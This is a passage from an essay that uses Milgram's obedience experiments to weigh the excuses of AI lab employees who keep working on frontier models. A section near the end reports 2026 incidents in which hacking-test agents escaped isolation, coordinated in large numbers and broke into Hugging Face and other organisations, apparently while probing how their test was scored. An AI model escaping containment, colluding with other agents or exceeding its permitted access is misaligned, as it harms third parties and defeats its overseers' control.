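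Turner's sharpest criticism is of people who, like Dean and Hassabis in 2018, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that signatories who stay should explain how staying fits the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave. They could reply that supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting a weapon. But the pledge also affects their junior colleagues, because an engineer who kept quiet because she expected the signatories to object had a better reason than one who merely hoped that someone would.

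### Available allies and willing colleagues

After the petition, a Google DeepMind employee who opposed the deal and knew about the signatures could no longer say she thought she was the only one. Employees elsewhere have had similar evidence since July 2026, when the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with more than 1,100 employees' signatures. Critics can fairly argue that this makes silence harder to excuse. Milgram's lone participant had to work out how to refuse by himself, but an employee who knows about such a letter can find people who share her concern and ask them what they intend to do.

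But signing a letter gives colleagues weaker support than refusing to work does. Milgram's two teachers stopped working in front of the participant, while somebody who signs a letter may be back at work on the same model an hour later. Turner himself doubted that a large group of employees could threaten to resign together. None of them would know how committed the others were, and the company could break up the group by offering a few of them large bonuses. An employee can therefore see hundreds of colleagues sign a letter she agrees with and still reasonably expect to be alone if she refuses a task. That makes it harder for her to refuse, but it doesn't excuse her for failing to sign or to ask a question in a meeting.

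Defenders can argue that if 1,000 well-informed people know about the risks and nearly all of them carry on, that seems to be evidence that carrying on is reasonable. On this view, an employee may learn something from her colleagues' judgment, as she does when she trusts the biologists about viruses. This is different from claiming that a high rate of obedience excuses people by itself.

How much an employee can learn from her colleagues' views depends on whether they made up their own minds. Suppose that 100 employees consider whether a release is acceptable, that each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and that 70 approve and 30 object. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that the release is acceptable by 1.5, and each independent objection divides them by 1.5. If all 100 judged independently, the surplus of 40 approvals would multiply the odds by about 11 million. If only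 ten thought about it, splitting seven to three, and the other 90 copied them, the vote would still be 70 to 30, but the surplus of independent approvals would be four and the odds would rise only about fivefold.

Self-selection also weakens colleagues' agreement as evidence that the work is right. People who think nobody should build frontier models seldom apply to a frontier lab, and some who come to think so leave. Most of the remaining staff would therefore approve of the work even if it were wrong. Their agreement is better evidence on a narrower question, such as whether a particular safety test was well designed, since people don't usually join or leave a company over that.

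The defenders' argument is strongest for a new employee who has heard experienced colleagues discuss the objections and explain why they reject them. It is much weaker for an employee who has only noticed that everyone keeps coming to work. She could ask three colleagues why they think the release is safe. Reasons that she can check would give her a better excuse if her colleagues turn out to be wrong. If all three say they assumed somebody else had looked into it, she has reason to investigate the release herself.

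## Walking out of a laboratory and resigning from a job

A participant in the baseline experiment could leave and keep his $4.50 payment. An employee who resigns from a frontier lab may lose her salary, a large block of shares and, if she is on a work visa, the right to stay in the country. Judged by what each would lose, she should have the better excuse for staying. Yet some critics of Milgram think his laboratory was harder to leave than an ordinary workplace.

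### Whether the laboratory was hard to leave

The sociologist Stefan Kühl (2009), in *How ordinary organisations produce brutality*, argued that Milgram had unintentionally built a small but fairly normal organisation, with a hierarchy, a purpose and rules of membership. He was answering critics such as Thomas Klatetzki, who argued that such experiments were extremely hard to leave. Klatetzki pointed out that when a participant protested, the experimenter ignored him and kept treating him as the teacher.

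Kühl replied that real organisations also ignore the first sign that somebody wants to leave. An employer may ask a person who gives notice to sleep on it, finish one last project or say on what terms he would stay. When a subordinate openly refuses a task, his boss usually starts with a friendly reminder, may then explain the reason, then gives an order, and only after that mentions dismissal. Kühl sees the experimenter's prods as a normal example of this routine.

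But an employee whose boss asks him to sleep on his resignation goes home for the night, whereas the participant had to answer on the spot. Few employers would tell an employee that he has no choice. The experimenter also didn't always stop after the fourth prod. Russell reports that in a late version with female participants, the experimenter told one woman to continue 26 times. She could still have walked out, but he didn't follow the rule that four refusals ended the session. So Klatetzki seems right that leaving was harder than the official procedure suggests, even if employers resist resignations too.

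### How participants came to feel bound

Kühl (2009), in *Ordinary Organizations*, suggests that people find it harder to quit something they joined freely, because quitting soon afterwards discredits their decision to join. His example is an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist Jerome Frank had people eat twelve dry, unsalted crackers. Most of those who were told that the experiment required it ate the crackers without objecting. One explained that he had chosen to take part and so felt obliged to do whatever the experimenter asked.

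Milgram's participants also lacked the polite excuses that people normally use when they leave a job. As Kühl points out, a participant couldn't say that his wife's employer had transferred her to another town, or that another experiment had made him a better offer. To leave, he more or less had to tell a scientist that the experiment was wrong. An AI lab employee can resign without telling anyone what she thinks of the work.

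Milgram added such pressures deliberately. Russell describes how Milgram built up what he called binding factors, which push people into doing things they would rather not do. They included the prods, the small steps between shocks, and the payment. Russell thinks the payment made participants feel they had a contract to fulfil. Russell (2014), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition*, gives an example from the version in which participants brought someone they knew. One man, whose son was the learner, tried to end the session by offering to give back their cheques. When the experimenter told him he had no other choice, he asked what that meant. The experimenter answered that they would have to discontinue the experiment, as the father wanted.

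Russell and Gregory (2011), in *Spinning an Organizational “Web of Obligation”?*, conclude that the procedure "both coerced and tempted" most participants into finishing. Coercion can excuse people who can't fairly be expected to resist it, but temptation usually doesn't excuse them. Most of what Russell and Gregory call coercion only made refusing awkward. Participants may have felt bound by a contract, but agreeing to help with a memory study isn't a promise to hurt anyone, just as signing an employment contract isn't a promise to hide a failed safety test.

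### Being able to leave, seeing it and paying for it

Suppose three people stay in a house where a crime is taking place. The first has been locked in. The second could leave but believes the door is locked. The third knows the door is unlocked but would have to walk ten miles home in a snowstorm. Each has a different excuse, and only the first is unable to leave.

The participants partly resemble the person who was wrong about the lock. They had little to lose by leaving, but the experimenter made it hard to see that they could, by treating each protest as an interruption. Money doesn't seem to have kept them there. Kühl notes that Milgram got similar results from unpaid Yale students.

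AI lab employees, by contrast, know that they can resign, since their contracts set out how, and many have watched colleagues do it. If they have an excuse for staying, it has to be what they would lose by leaving. How good that excuse is depends on facts about each employee's life that hardly mattered in Milgram's laboratory.

### What an employee stands to lose

Frontier labs pay many of their staff partly in shares. The shares vest (become the employee's property) in stages, often over four years, and someone who resigns loses any that haven't vested. Since another instalment is usually only a few months away, an employee who intends to leave after the next one can keep putting it off for years. Staff at a private company can generally sell even their vested shares only when the company allows it.

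Well-known researchers can find another job easily. In 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But the largest offers come from companies that build the same kind of system. A researcher who thinks her employer is unusually careless can move to a rival and perhaps earn more. If she thinks nobody should be doing the work, she has to look for a job that probably pays much less.

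Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties their right to stay to a job with an employer who sponsors them. If the job ends, they have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. If they leave, a spouse or child whose visa depends on theirs has to leave too. An engineer can avoid most of this by finding a new sponsor before resigning, but one who is fired for objecting can't choose when the job ends.

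### OpenAI's exit agreements

For a time, departing OpenAI staff could also lose vested equity, earned over several years, if they refused to sign an agreement. It barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. One researcher had refused to sign that spring, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

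Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Later that month OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Under these terms, people who leave can criticise the company but must still keep its information confidential.

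These agreements came closer to a real threat than anything in Milgram's laboratory, because the company was threatening to take away something people already owned. But the threat was meant to stop people from speaking out, and someone who resigned and signed could keep what they owned. The agreements therefore help to excuse former employees who kept quiet before May 2024, though they do much less to excuse people who stayed and kept building models.

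### Laws that protect people who speak up

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has forbidden large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, or to people inside the company who can deal with it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Most engineers, and all outside contractors, have to rely on other laws, such as an older California law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

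The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and from August 2026 it also covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide, and companies couldn't make them sign the protection away.

All these measures make it safer to report a danger, but none of them compensates a person who resigns because she disagrees with what her company is doing. A court may also take years to decide whether a company dismissed an engineer unlawfully, which is little help if he has 60 days to leave the country. Even so, fear is a weaker excuse for an employee on a Californian risk team who keeps silent about a serious danger than for a contractor who does the same.

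### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there for four months and that shares start to vest after six. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

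By his own account, waiting another two months would have earned him his first shares. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. This makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, though he could still be wrong about the danger. Mills also points out that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably had vested shares.

Coxon gave up his shares, but he still has equity in OpenAI, and with three years of pretraining research behind him he can easily find another job. His choice shows that a young researcher in that position can leave. Critics of lab staff may argue that others can therefore do the same, but his case is weak evidence about an engineer with no savings and two children whose visas depend on his.

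We also can't assume that everyone who stayed shared Coxon's worries but preferred the money. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. A colleague with the same facts could reasonably expect a better outcome, and she would need an excuse for staying only if she had formed that expectation carelessly.

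### Losing a livelihood and forgoing a fortune

The Model Penal Code limits the defence of duress to threats of unlawful force, so an employee who fears for her job cannot use it. Morally, we might still excuse a man who backdates an invoice because he would otherwise lose the only income that feeds his children. We wouldn't excuse him for hiding a fault in an aircraft's brakes for the same reason. The more harm somebody helps to do, the more we can fairly expect them to give up to avoid it.

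It is less clear whether giving up a fortune counts as a cost of this kind. Nobody would excuse a getaway driver because the robbers had offered him $10 million instead of $10,000. The larger offer is harder to refuse, but only because it gives him a stronger selfish reason to accept. By the same reasoning, an employee doesn't gain an excuse for staying when her lab offers her another $5 million in shares.

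This depends more on what her life would be like afterwards than on whether she owns the shares yet. Someone who can't pay the rent has lost something nearly everyone needs, which isn't true of someone who can't retire at 35. Ownership can't be the whole explanation, because she doesn't own next month's salary either, and losing a salary can plainly be a serious loss.

Suppose a senior researcher gets a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $3 million a year, and could move to a university for $200,000. A junior engineer earns $200,000, has almost no shares, and would have no income if he left. By resigning, she would give up $3.3 million a year, more than 16 times what he would. But he has the better excuse for staying, because she would still earn as much after resigning as he does now.

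She might answer that she bought a house counting on her shares to pay for it, and will have to sell it if she resigns. That would be hard on her family. But if she already had serious doubts about the work when she bought the house, tracing applies, because she chose to make leaving expensive. If the doubts came later, she deserves more sympathy, but we can still ask someone to sell a large house if she would otherwise help to do serious harm.

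An employee who means to give her shares to charity can argue that she will do more good with the money than she does harm at work. That would be a justification, unlike the claim that the money was too hard to give up, and it depends on whether her estimates of the good and the harm are right.

### A senior researcher, an engineer on a visa and a contractor

Suppose that all three work on a model that their lab is wrong to release, and that each of them knows enough to see this. (If they don't know, they may have the excuse of ignorance, whatever it would cost them to leave.)

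The senior researcher has several million dollars in vested shares and hears from a recruiter most weeks. If she left, she would lose a great deal of future wealth, some standing and a project she cares about. Those losses don't amount to duress, and they hardly count as mitigation, because she could resign now and live comfortably for the rest of her life. Any excuse she has must rest on something else.

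The engineer on the visa has been at the lab for two years, and his wife and daughter are in the country only because of his job. That does mitigate his blame for staying, but it would amount to duress only in an unusual case, such as if he had to return to a country where the government would imprison him. His excuse also weakens with time. He can look for another sponsor while he is still employed, so the wait may excuse him for staying another four months, but not another four years unless he keeps looking and nobody will sponsor him.

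The contractor tests the model's answers for $30 an hour through an agency, which renews his contract every month. He could leave more easily than anyone, since nobody would ask him to reconsider. But he has no savings, and if he complains, the agency can let his contract lapse without having to dismiss him. If he has no other work, he has a fairly good claim to mitigation, but that claim would come close to duress only if losing the work put his home or medical care at risk. He also has less to excuse, because he contributes less to the release and has no say in it.

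So an excuse based on cost tends to be best for the people with the least influence.

### The reply that someone else would do it

Many employees would say that resigning is pointless because the lab would hire somebody else to do the same work. This is an attempt to justify staying on the grounds that it makes nothing worse, and it would apply equally to someone who knew everything, was under no pressure and could afford to leave tomorrow. If the justification fails, it doesn't provide an excuse, though an employee who honestly believed it may be less to blame than one who didn't care.

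Milgram's participants couldn't argue that refusing would change nothing, because when a man refused, the session ended and the learner was safe from further shocks. An employee's refusal rarely stops a model, so this difference between the laboratory and the job helps excuse her.

How much it helps depends on how replaceable she is. Suppose the lab has a 95 percent chance of filling her post, and her successor would do 90 percent of what she does. On average the lab keeps 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent, of her contribution and loses only 14 percent. For a rare specialist the figures might be 60 and 70 percent, so the lab would keep only 42 percent and lose 58 percent. High pay is some evidence that someone is hard to replace, since companies don't usually pay millions of dollars a year for work that the next applicant could do equally well. The argument is therefore much stronger for the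 contractor than for the senior researcher.

The argument that the lab could replace anyone who resigned also works for only one person at a time. If 200 researchers each stay for that reason, the lab keeps all 200, although it might need years to replace them all. And the argument doesn't excuse some acts at all. An engineer who falsifies a test report can't defend herself by saying that a colleague would have done so if she had refused.

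A stronger version of the defence is that the replacement would be worse. If a careful engineer leaves a safety team and the lab gives her job to someone who approves everything, her resignation may make the model more dangerous. This could well justify staying in a job where her care makes a difference. It is less convincing for someone who mainly makes models more capable, unless she can name something she has changed. Saying that she might be needed later is not enough, because nearly anyone could say that in any year.

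Companies use the same reasoning about themselves. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates Coxon's posts into Turkish, Coxon thinks people at Anthropic understand the risks well but don't trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they must build the technology themselves. He objects that this would take extraordinary confidence that there is no better option, and he thinks agreements between the American labs have become more feasible. If he is right, the claim that the technology will be built anyway is partly a prediction about what people like those at Anthropic will do.

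According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself and presented it as one more warning from an insider. The replacement argument overlooks this warning, which remains after someone else takes over his research.

### Objecting, refusing a task and changing teams

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to a dissatisfied member of an organisation: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means objecting from inside. Turner tried voice at Google DeepMind before he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used voice without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was correct and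 that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Objecting early may also make it easier to refuse later. Kühl cites an analysis of recordings from Milgram's version of the experiment in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Of the 21 participants who eventually refused, 12 had challenged the experimenter by 150 volts. None of the 19 who obeyed to the end had objected before that point. Perhaps the people who objected early were more determined from the start. But somebody who has already told her manager that a test worries her can at least refuse to sign it without seeming to have changed her mind suddenly.

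Employees can also refuse one task and keep the job. Kühl's example is Florian Pfaff, a German army major who refused to provide logistic support for what he considered an illegal war against Iraq. The army disciplined him but didn't dismiss him straight away, and a court later annulled the penalty. Kühl's account of how bosses respond to refusal suggests that this is fairly normal, since dismissal is the last of several steps. An engineer can therefore often refuse and find out how serious the consequences will be before she faces them. But Kühl also says that even a small open refusal causes alarm, because it raises doubt about whether the member accepts other instructions.

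When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, many participants avoided an open refusal by giving weaker shocks than ordered or reporting shocks they had not given. This protected the learner. Quietly doing a bad job at a frontier lab may protect nobody, because a carelessly built safeguard or a half-finished test can make a model more dangerous. An employee who wants to stop contributing to a project does better to ask for a transfer. She usually gives up much less than she would by resigning, and she keeps her salary and probably her visa. The lab may give her old work to somebody else, but she is no longer the person doing it, and she may be able to do something useful in the new team.

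These options limit how much the hardship of resigning can excuse. The engineer on the visa may have a good excuse for not leaving this month, but it doesn't excuse signing a report he knows is false or never asking to move to another team. He would need to show that refusing to sign or asking to move was also too risky. He may be able to if his manager has dismissed people for less, but if nobody on his team has ever tried, he is only guessing at the risk.

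## A protesting victim and an uncertain future harm

A participant in Milgram's experiment who kept pressing switches could hear someone who seemed to be in pain. An engineer who signs a false safety report hears no victim, and the report may never lead to harm. Critics of the labs worry mostly about speculative harm, which is uncertain, lies in the future and has no identified victim yet. People can easily contribute to such harm without noticing, which may excuse them. Risking a harm may also be less wrong than inflicting one, but that would be a justification rather than an excuse.

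### Bringing the learner closer

Milgram tested how much the learner's distance affected obedience by comparing four groups of 40 men, starting with the baseline experiment. Haslam and colleagues confirmed the results using his handwritten data sheets.

| What the participant perceived | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts (baseline experiment) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
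| The learner's voice from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The learner in the same room, with the participant holding his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Hearing the learner's voice made almost no difference to obedience. This is surprising because *The Obedience Experiments* reports that the learner began to yelp at 75 volts, long before the first pounding in the baseline experiment. Putting the learner in the same room had a much larger effect. The difference of four men between the last two groups could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 26 to 12 is too large to be explained that way.

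Milgram ran these groups at different times, so something besides distance may have changed between them. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by assigning 160 people at random to four seating arrangements. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 57 of the 80 participants who shared a room with the learner followed every instruction, compared with 70 of the 80 who did not. For ethical reasons the sessions stopped at 150 volts, so nobody knows how many would have continued to the end of Milgram's scale.

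Doliński and Grzyb think that participants were torn between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, and that it is harder to do either to someone in the same room. Obedience was highest when the experimenter sat with the participant and the learner was elsewhere. Offices are usually arranged in a similar way, with an engineer's manager down the corridor and the people her work might harm somewhere else.

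Some participants kept giving shocks even when the victim was within arm's reach. Milgram describes Bruno Batta, a 37-year-old welder, who forced the learner's hand onto the shock plate while the learner begged him to stop. Batta told the learner to answer and "get it over with", and after 450 volts he politely asked the experimenter what came next.

Distance made it easier for participants to hurt the learner, but the pain ratings from the baseline experiment show that they still knew they were hurting him. At most, the wall between them made it harder for participants to take that knowledge seriously, which is a reason to blame them less.

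### What the proximity series leaves out

None of this is direct evidence of how people respond to uncertain harm. In all four versions, a participant who believed the shocks were real had reason to think he was hurting one particular man at that moment. Milgram varied how much of the suffering the participant perceived and, in the version with the shock plate, how directly he caused it, but not how likely the suffering was or when it would happen.

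Milgram came closest to changing the probability of harm when he had the learner mention heart trouble before the shocks began, which should have made a serious injury seem more likely. In one version, 26 of the 40 participants obeyed to the end, one more than when the learner protested without mentioning his heart at the start. In two later versions with heart trouble, 20 and 19 of 40 obeyed, but Haslam and colleagues found that the heart trouble had no effect once they allowed for other differences. Participants seem to have reacted more to where the learner was than to a fact that made his death more likely. However, the experimenter kept telling them that the shocks weren't dangerous, so some may not have thought the risk was any higher.

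It mattered who the learner was. When he was a participant's friend or relative, only 3 of 20 participants went to the end. In every version, the participant had at least some idea who the learner was.

The Amsterdam and Utrecht studies are closer to office work because the harm was a future panic or a lost job. Most participants obeyed in both. There is good evidence that distance makes obedience easier, but neither study varied how likely the harm was, so there is much weaker evidence about how a small chance of distant harm affects obedience.

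### Five differences at once

Speculative harm differs in five ways from a shock to a man in the next room, and these differences don't all have the same effect on blame.

| Difference | Example | Does it make the act less wrong? | Does it make the wrong harder to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | A man fires one shot into a wood where people seldom walk | Somewhat, because he probably won't hit anybody | Yes, because usually nothing happens |
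| Delay | A walker leaves broken glass in a wood, and years later it cuts a child | Hardly | Yes, because she has long since gone home |
| Unidentified victims | A cook serves spoiled meat to a full restaurant | No | Yes, because he has nobody in particular to picture |
| Many contributors | Each of a thousand households tips a little poison into a river | Only if one household's share really makes no difference | Yes, because no single bucket kills a fish |
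| Offsetting benefits | A surgeon performs an operation that kills one patient in 200 but saves the rest | Yes, if there is no safer way to save them | Sometimes, because the good results draw attention away from the deaths |

The broken glass example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. A delay may give other people time to prevent the harm, but then the act is less wrong because the harm is less likely. The walker can't assume that somebody will pick up the glass.

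Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference from any one button, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit thought each of them acts wrongly because of what they do together. His example is almost a version of Milgram's experiment in which a thousand people share the switch. It also shows why people who each contribute a little may not see the wrong they are part of. As Milgram wrote of divided labour in general, "no one is confronted with the consequences of his decision".

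Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, described how people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become "numbly indifferent" to people who are "one of many" in a much larger problem. This helps explain why a kind person might work on something that endangers thousands. It is a poor excuse for someone who understands how many people are at risk, though, because each of them matters as much as the one person she would have rescued.

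### A hundred people nobody can name

Suppose a lab is about to release an AI health assistant to a million people. An engineer knows that one safeguard is missing and will take another month to build. Releasing the assistant now will raise each user's chance of serious harm during that month by 1 in 10,000. She signs the release anyway. With a million users, 100 more people will be seriously harmed on average.

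Nobody can identify these people before the release, and possibly not afterwards either. If 5,000 of the million would have suffered similar harm that month without the assistant, a total of 5,100 could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Milgram's participant endangered one man, while the engineer endangers many users. If the users' risks are independent of one another, there is about a 95 percent chance that between 80 and 120 of them will be harmed, and practically no chance that none will. The engineer doesn't know who will be harmed, but she knows almost for certain that somebody will, so it would be misleading to call this harm uncertain.

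A different fault might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of harming all one million users at once. The average number harmed is still 100, but there is a 99.99 percent chance that nobody is harmed. The catastrophes that critics of the labs fear are more like this. They are harder to notice because people learn so little about them from experience. Suppose a lab has made 20 releases without an accident. If the risk was 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance of that record was 99.8 percent. If the risk was 1 in 100, it was still 82 percent. So the clean record is only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk is 100 times as great.

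The engineer might say the risk was worth taking, which would be a justification, or that she never noticed it, which would be an excuse. She can't honestly say both about the same risk, because she must have noticed it to decide it was worth taking. If she weighed the risk and misjudged it, she can still plead an honest error, but then we should ask how carefully she weighed it.

### Unknown odds, small shares and real benefits

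Real engineers never get a figure like 1 in 10,000, as defenders of lab staff can point out, but a risk isn't small just because it is unknown. Suppose the engineer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected number of people harmed would be 1,000, 100 or 10, which averages 370. This is higher than the 100 from her middle estimate because the high estimate raises the average far more than the low one lowers it.

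This kind of reasoning goes wrong when the figures have no basis. Anyone can claim that a software update has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, and nobody could work if they had to take every such claim seriously. The engineer needs some evidence for her three estimates, such as test results or the record of similar products. If she has none, she has a better excuse for getting the risk wrong, as long as she couldn't easily have found any.

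The size of an employee's share of the harm matters less than whether she could have made a difference. If 500 people worked on the release and 100 victims were expected, an equal share is only one fifth of a person each. But if an engineer had a 5 percent chance of persuading the lab to wait for the safeguard, objecting would have spared five people on average. A colleague with the same share but no chance of persuading anyone would have spared nobody by objecting. Whether the engineer could have made a difference is also the weak point in the argument that the lab would simply replace her.

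The most serious objection is that the work may prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose the health assistant prevents 600 serious illnesses a year. The engineer is deciding whether to release it now or in a month, so the 100 victims should be weighed against the 50 illnesses it would prevent in that month, not against all 600. Waiting would therefore be better by 50 people. If the assistant prevented 2,400 illnesses a year, a month's delay would mean 200 more illnesses, and releasing it now might be right, at least if users knew about the risk. So the defenders' argument can succeed, but it has to compare the danger of a hasty release with the benefits lost by waiting, not with all the benefits of AI.

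### People who agree about the danger and disagree about the job

The biggest disagreement is whether the labs' main work does more harm than good. People who take the danger equally seriously have reached opposite conclusions about working there.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for almost seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't yet justify the risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't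 let any company try to build it.

He gave two main reasons for joining anyway. First, he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence and support regulation. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. Second, he thinks working at a harmful company can be right if one's own work there does enough good.

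Jacob Coxon shared much of this fear but resigned from Anthropic. Outside the labs, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, hardly any benefit could justify working towards it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, which would leave time to deal with its dangers.

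Carlsmith's argument defends his own job well, but it covers fewer of his colleagues than it might seem to. He acknowledges that somebody who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to add to the harm. An engineer who makes models more capable has to say what good her own work does, because she can't rely on the good that Carlsmith hopes to do. He also thinks that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would otherwise build it, so any defence of that work depends heavily on the replacement argument.

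His argument about benefits resembles the health assistant's one-month delay. He thinks that even someone who cares only about people alive today would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years, because the benefits would still come and the risk would be lower. Defenders who point to future cures need to explain why those cures can't wait for better safety research. They can answer that some patients would die during the delay, which is why the size of the risk matters so much.

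Disagreement among experts doesn't make the work safe. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge think it will collapse, a coach driver who hears this has good reason to take another route. But the disagreement makes a wrong choice easier to excuse in someone who has studied both sides.

Carlsmith couldn't plead that he had overlooked the danger. He wrote that Anthropic itself might play an important role in human extinction, and that everyone who chooses to work there should "face this fact directly". If he is wrong to work there, he can plead that he misjudged a hard question after years of studying it. That is a fairly good case for mitigation, though ignoring new evidence would weaken it. He said he hopes to admit the mistake and leave if he comes to think he has made one.

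### From predictions to break-ins

An employee who waits for new evidence has to decide what would count. A reader of Carlsmith's post quotes Holden Karnofsky, who also went to work at Anthropic, on this question. Karnofsky said that if he ran an AI company, concrete signs of malign intent in a model able to do unlimited harm would be enough to make him want no part of it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. A critic might object that this means waiting for an equivalent of the victim's pounding on the wall in the obedience experiments, when the harm may come without any such warning.

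Some of the harm occurred in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

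These victims were identifiable. Before July, a person setting up a hacking test could perhaps regard an escape onto someone else's computers as a remote possibility. She no longer can, so she has little excuse if she isolates the next test poorly.

Milgram's participants heard the learner within seconds of giving a shock, but the people responsible for OpenAI's test learned that they had harmed a real company only after the attack was over. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, that its agents had probably carried it out.

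However, breaking into a company's computers is very different from killing everyone, and we can't infer from these incidents how likely the larger catastrophe is. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour may not be typical of ordinary use. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This is reassuring about hostility but less so about safety, because it means a system can do real damage while pursuing a trivial goal.

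How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose such break-ins are twice as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent should now put it at about 18 percent, while a sceptic who thought it was 1 percent should put it at about 2 percent. They still disagree about whether the work is worth the risk. A sceptic at a lab may therefore have a reasonable excuse for underestimating extinction risk, but not for ignoring the risk of another break-in.

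### Putting consequences into words

Some of Milgram's participants worried about harm before it happened. Bidhan Parmar, who teaches ethics at the Darden School of Business, studied more than 1,000 pages of transcripts and found that participants who eventually refused tended to speculate aloud about consequences. One said, "Suppose he gets all these wrong", and wondered what would happen when the shocks became extremely painful. Those who refused also spoke more in the first person, as in "I can't keep doing this to him." Those who obeyed tended to ask about procedure, such as whether to read the words fast or slowly.

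The man who said "Suppose" was thinking about a shock he had not yet given and might never have to give. Like an AI lab employee, he had to imagine the harm. Parmar's finding is therefore more relevant to speculative harm than the proximity series, in which Milgram brought the suffering closer and participants didn't need to imagine it.

As with Burger's finding about responsibility, the talking may not have caused anyone to refuse. It wasn't enough for Fred Prozi, who asked, "What if he's dead in there?", and repeatedly begged the experimenter to look in on the learner. But he left the decision to the experimenter, who said he couldn't look in once they had started, and Prozi carried on at 450 volts.

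Parmar points out that everyday choices are usually more ambiguous than Milgram's, so people may not notice that there is a problem. That makes it more important for employees to describe the consequences of their decisions. People in a release meeting can spend an hour discussing whether the "residual risk" is "within tolerance" without mentioning anyone who might be harmed. If the engineer says that about 100 users will probably come to serious harm in the first month, her colleagues may still approve the release, but they will find it harder to claim they hadn't realised what they were approving.

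### People whose job is to foresee harm

A safety tester who says she didn't see a danger has a much weaker excuse than a recruiter who says the same, because the tester's job is to predict harms that aren't yet visible. Restaurants need food inspectors because customers can't see bacteria, so an inspector who passes a contaminated kitchen can't excuse himself by saying that bacteria are too small to see.

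But a tester doesn't have to predict every harm. Suppose she uses the best available methods, asks outside specialists where she is unsure, and reports which dangers she couldn't test for. If the model then causes a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, she has a very good excuse, and perhaps did nothing wrong, because her job required her to look carefully and she did.

She might also say that she knew the number but, like Slovic's numbed observers of a crowd, couldn't feel its importance. That could be a small mitigation for most people, but it is a weaker one for her because she knows that people tend to feel little in response to numbers and can take steps against it. She could describe one likely victim in her report, or ask her colleagues whether they would approve the release if their own parents were among the million users.

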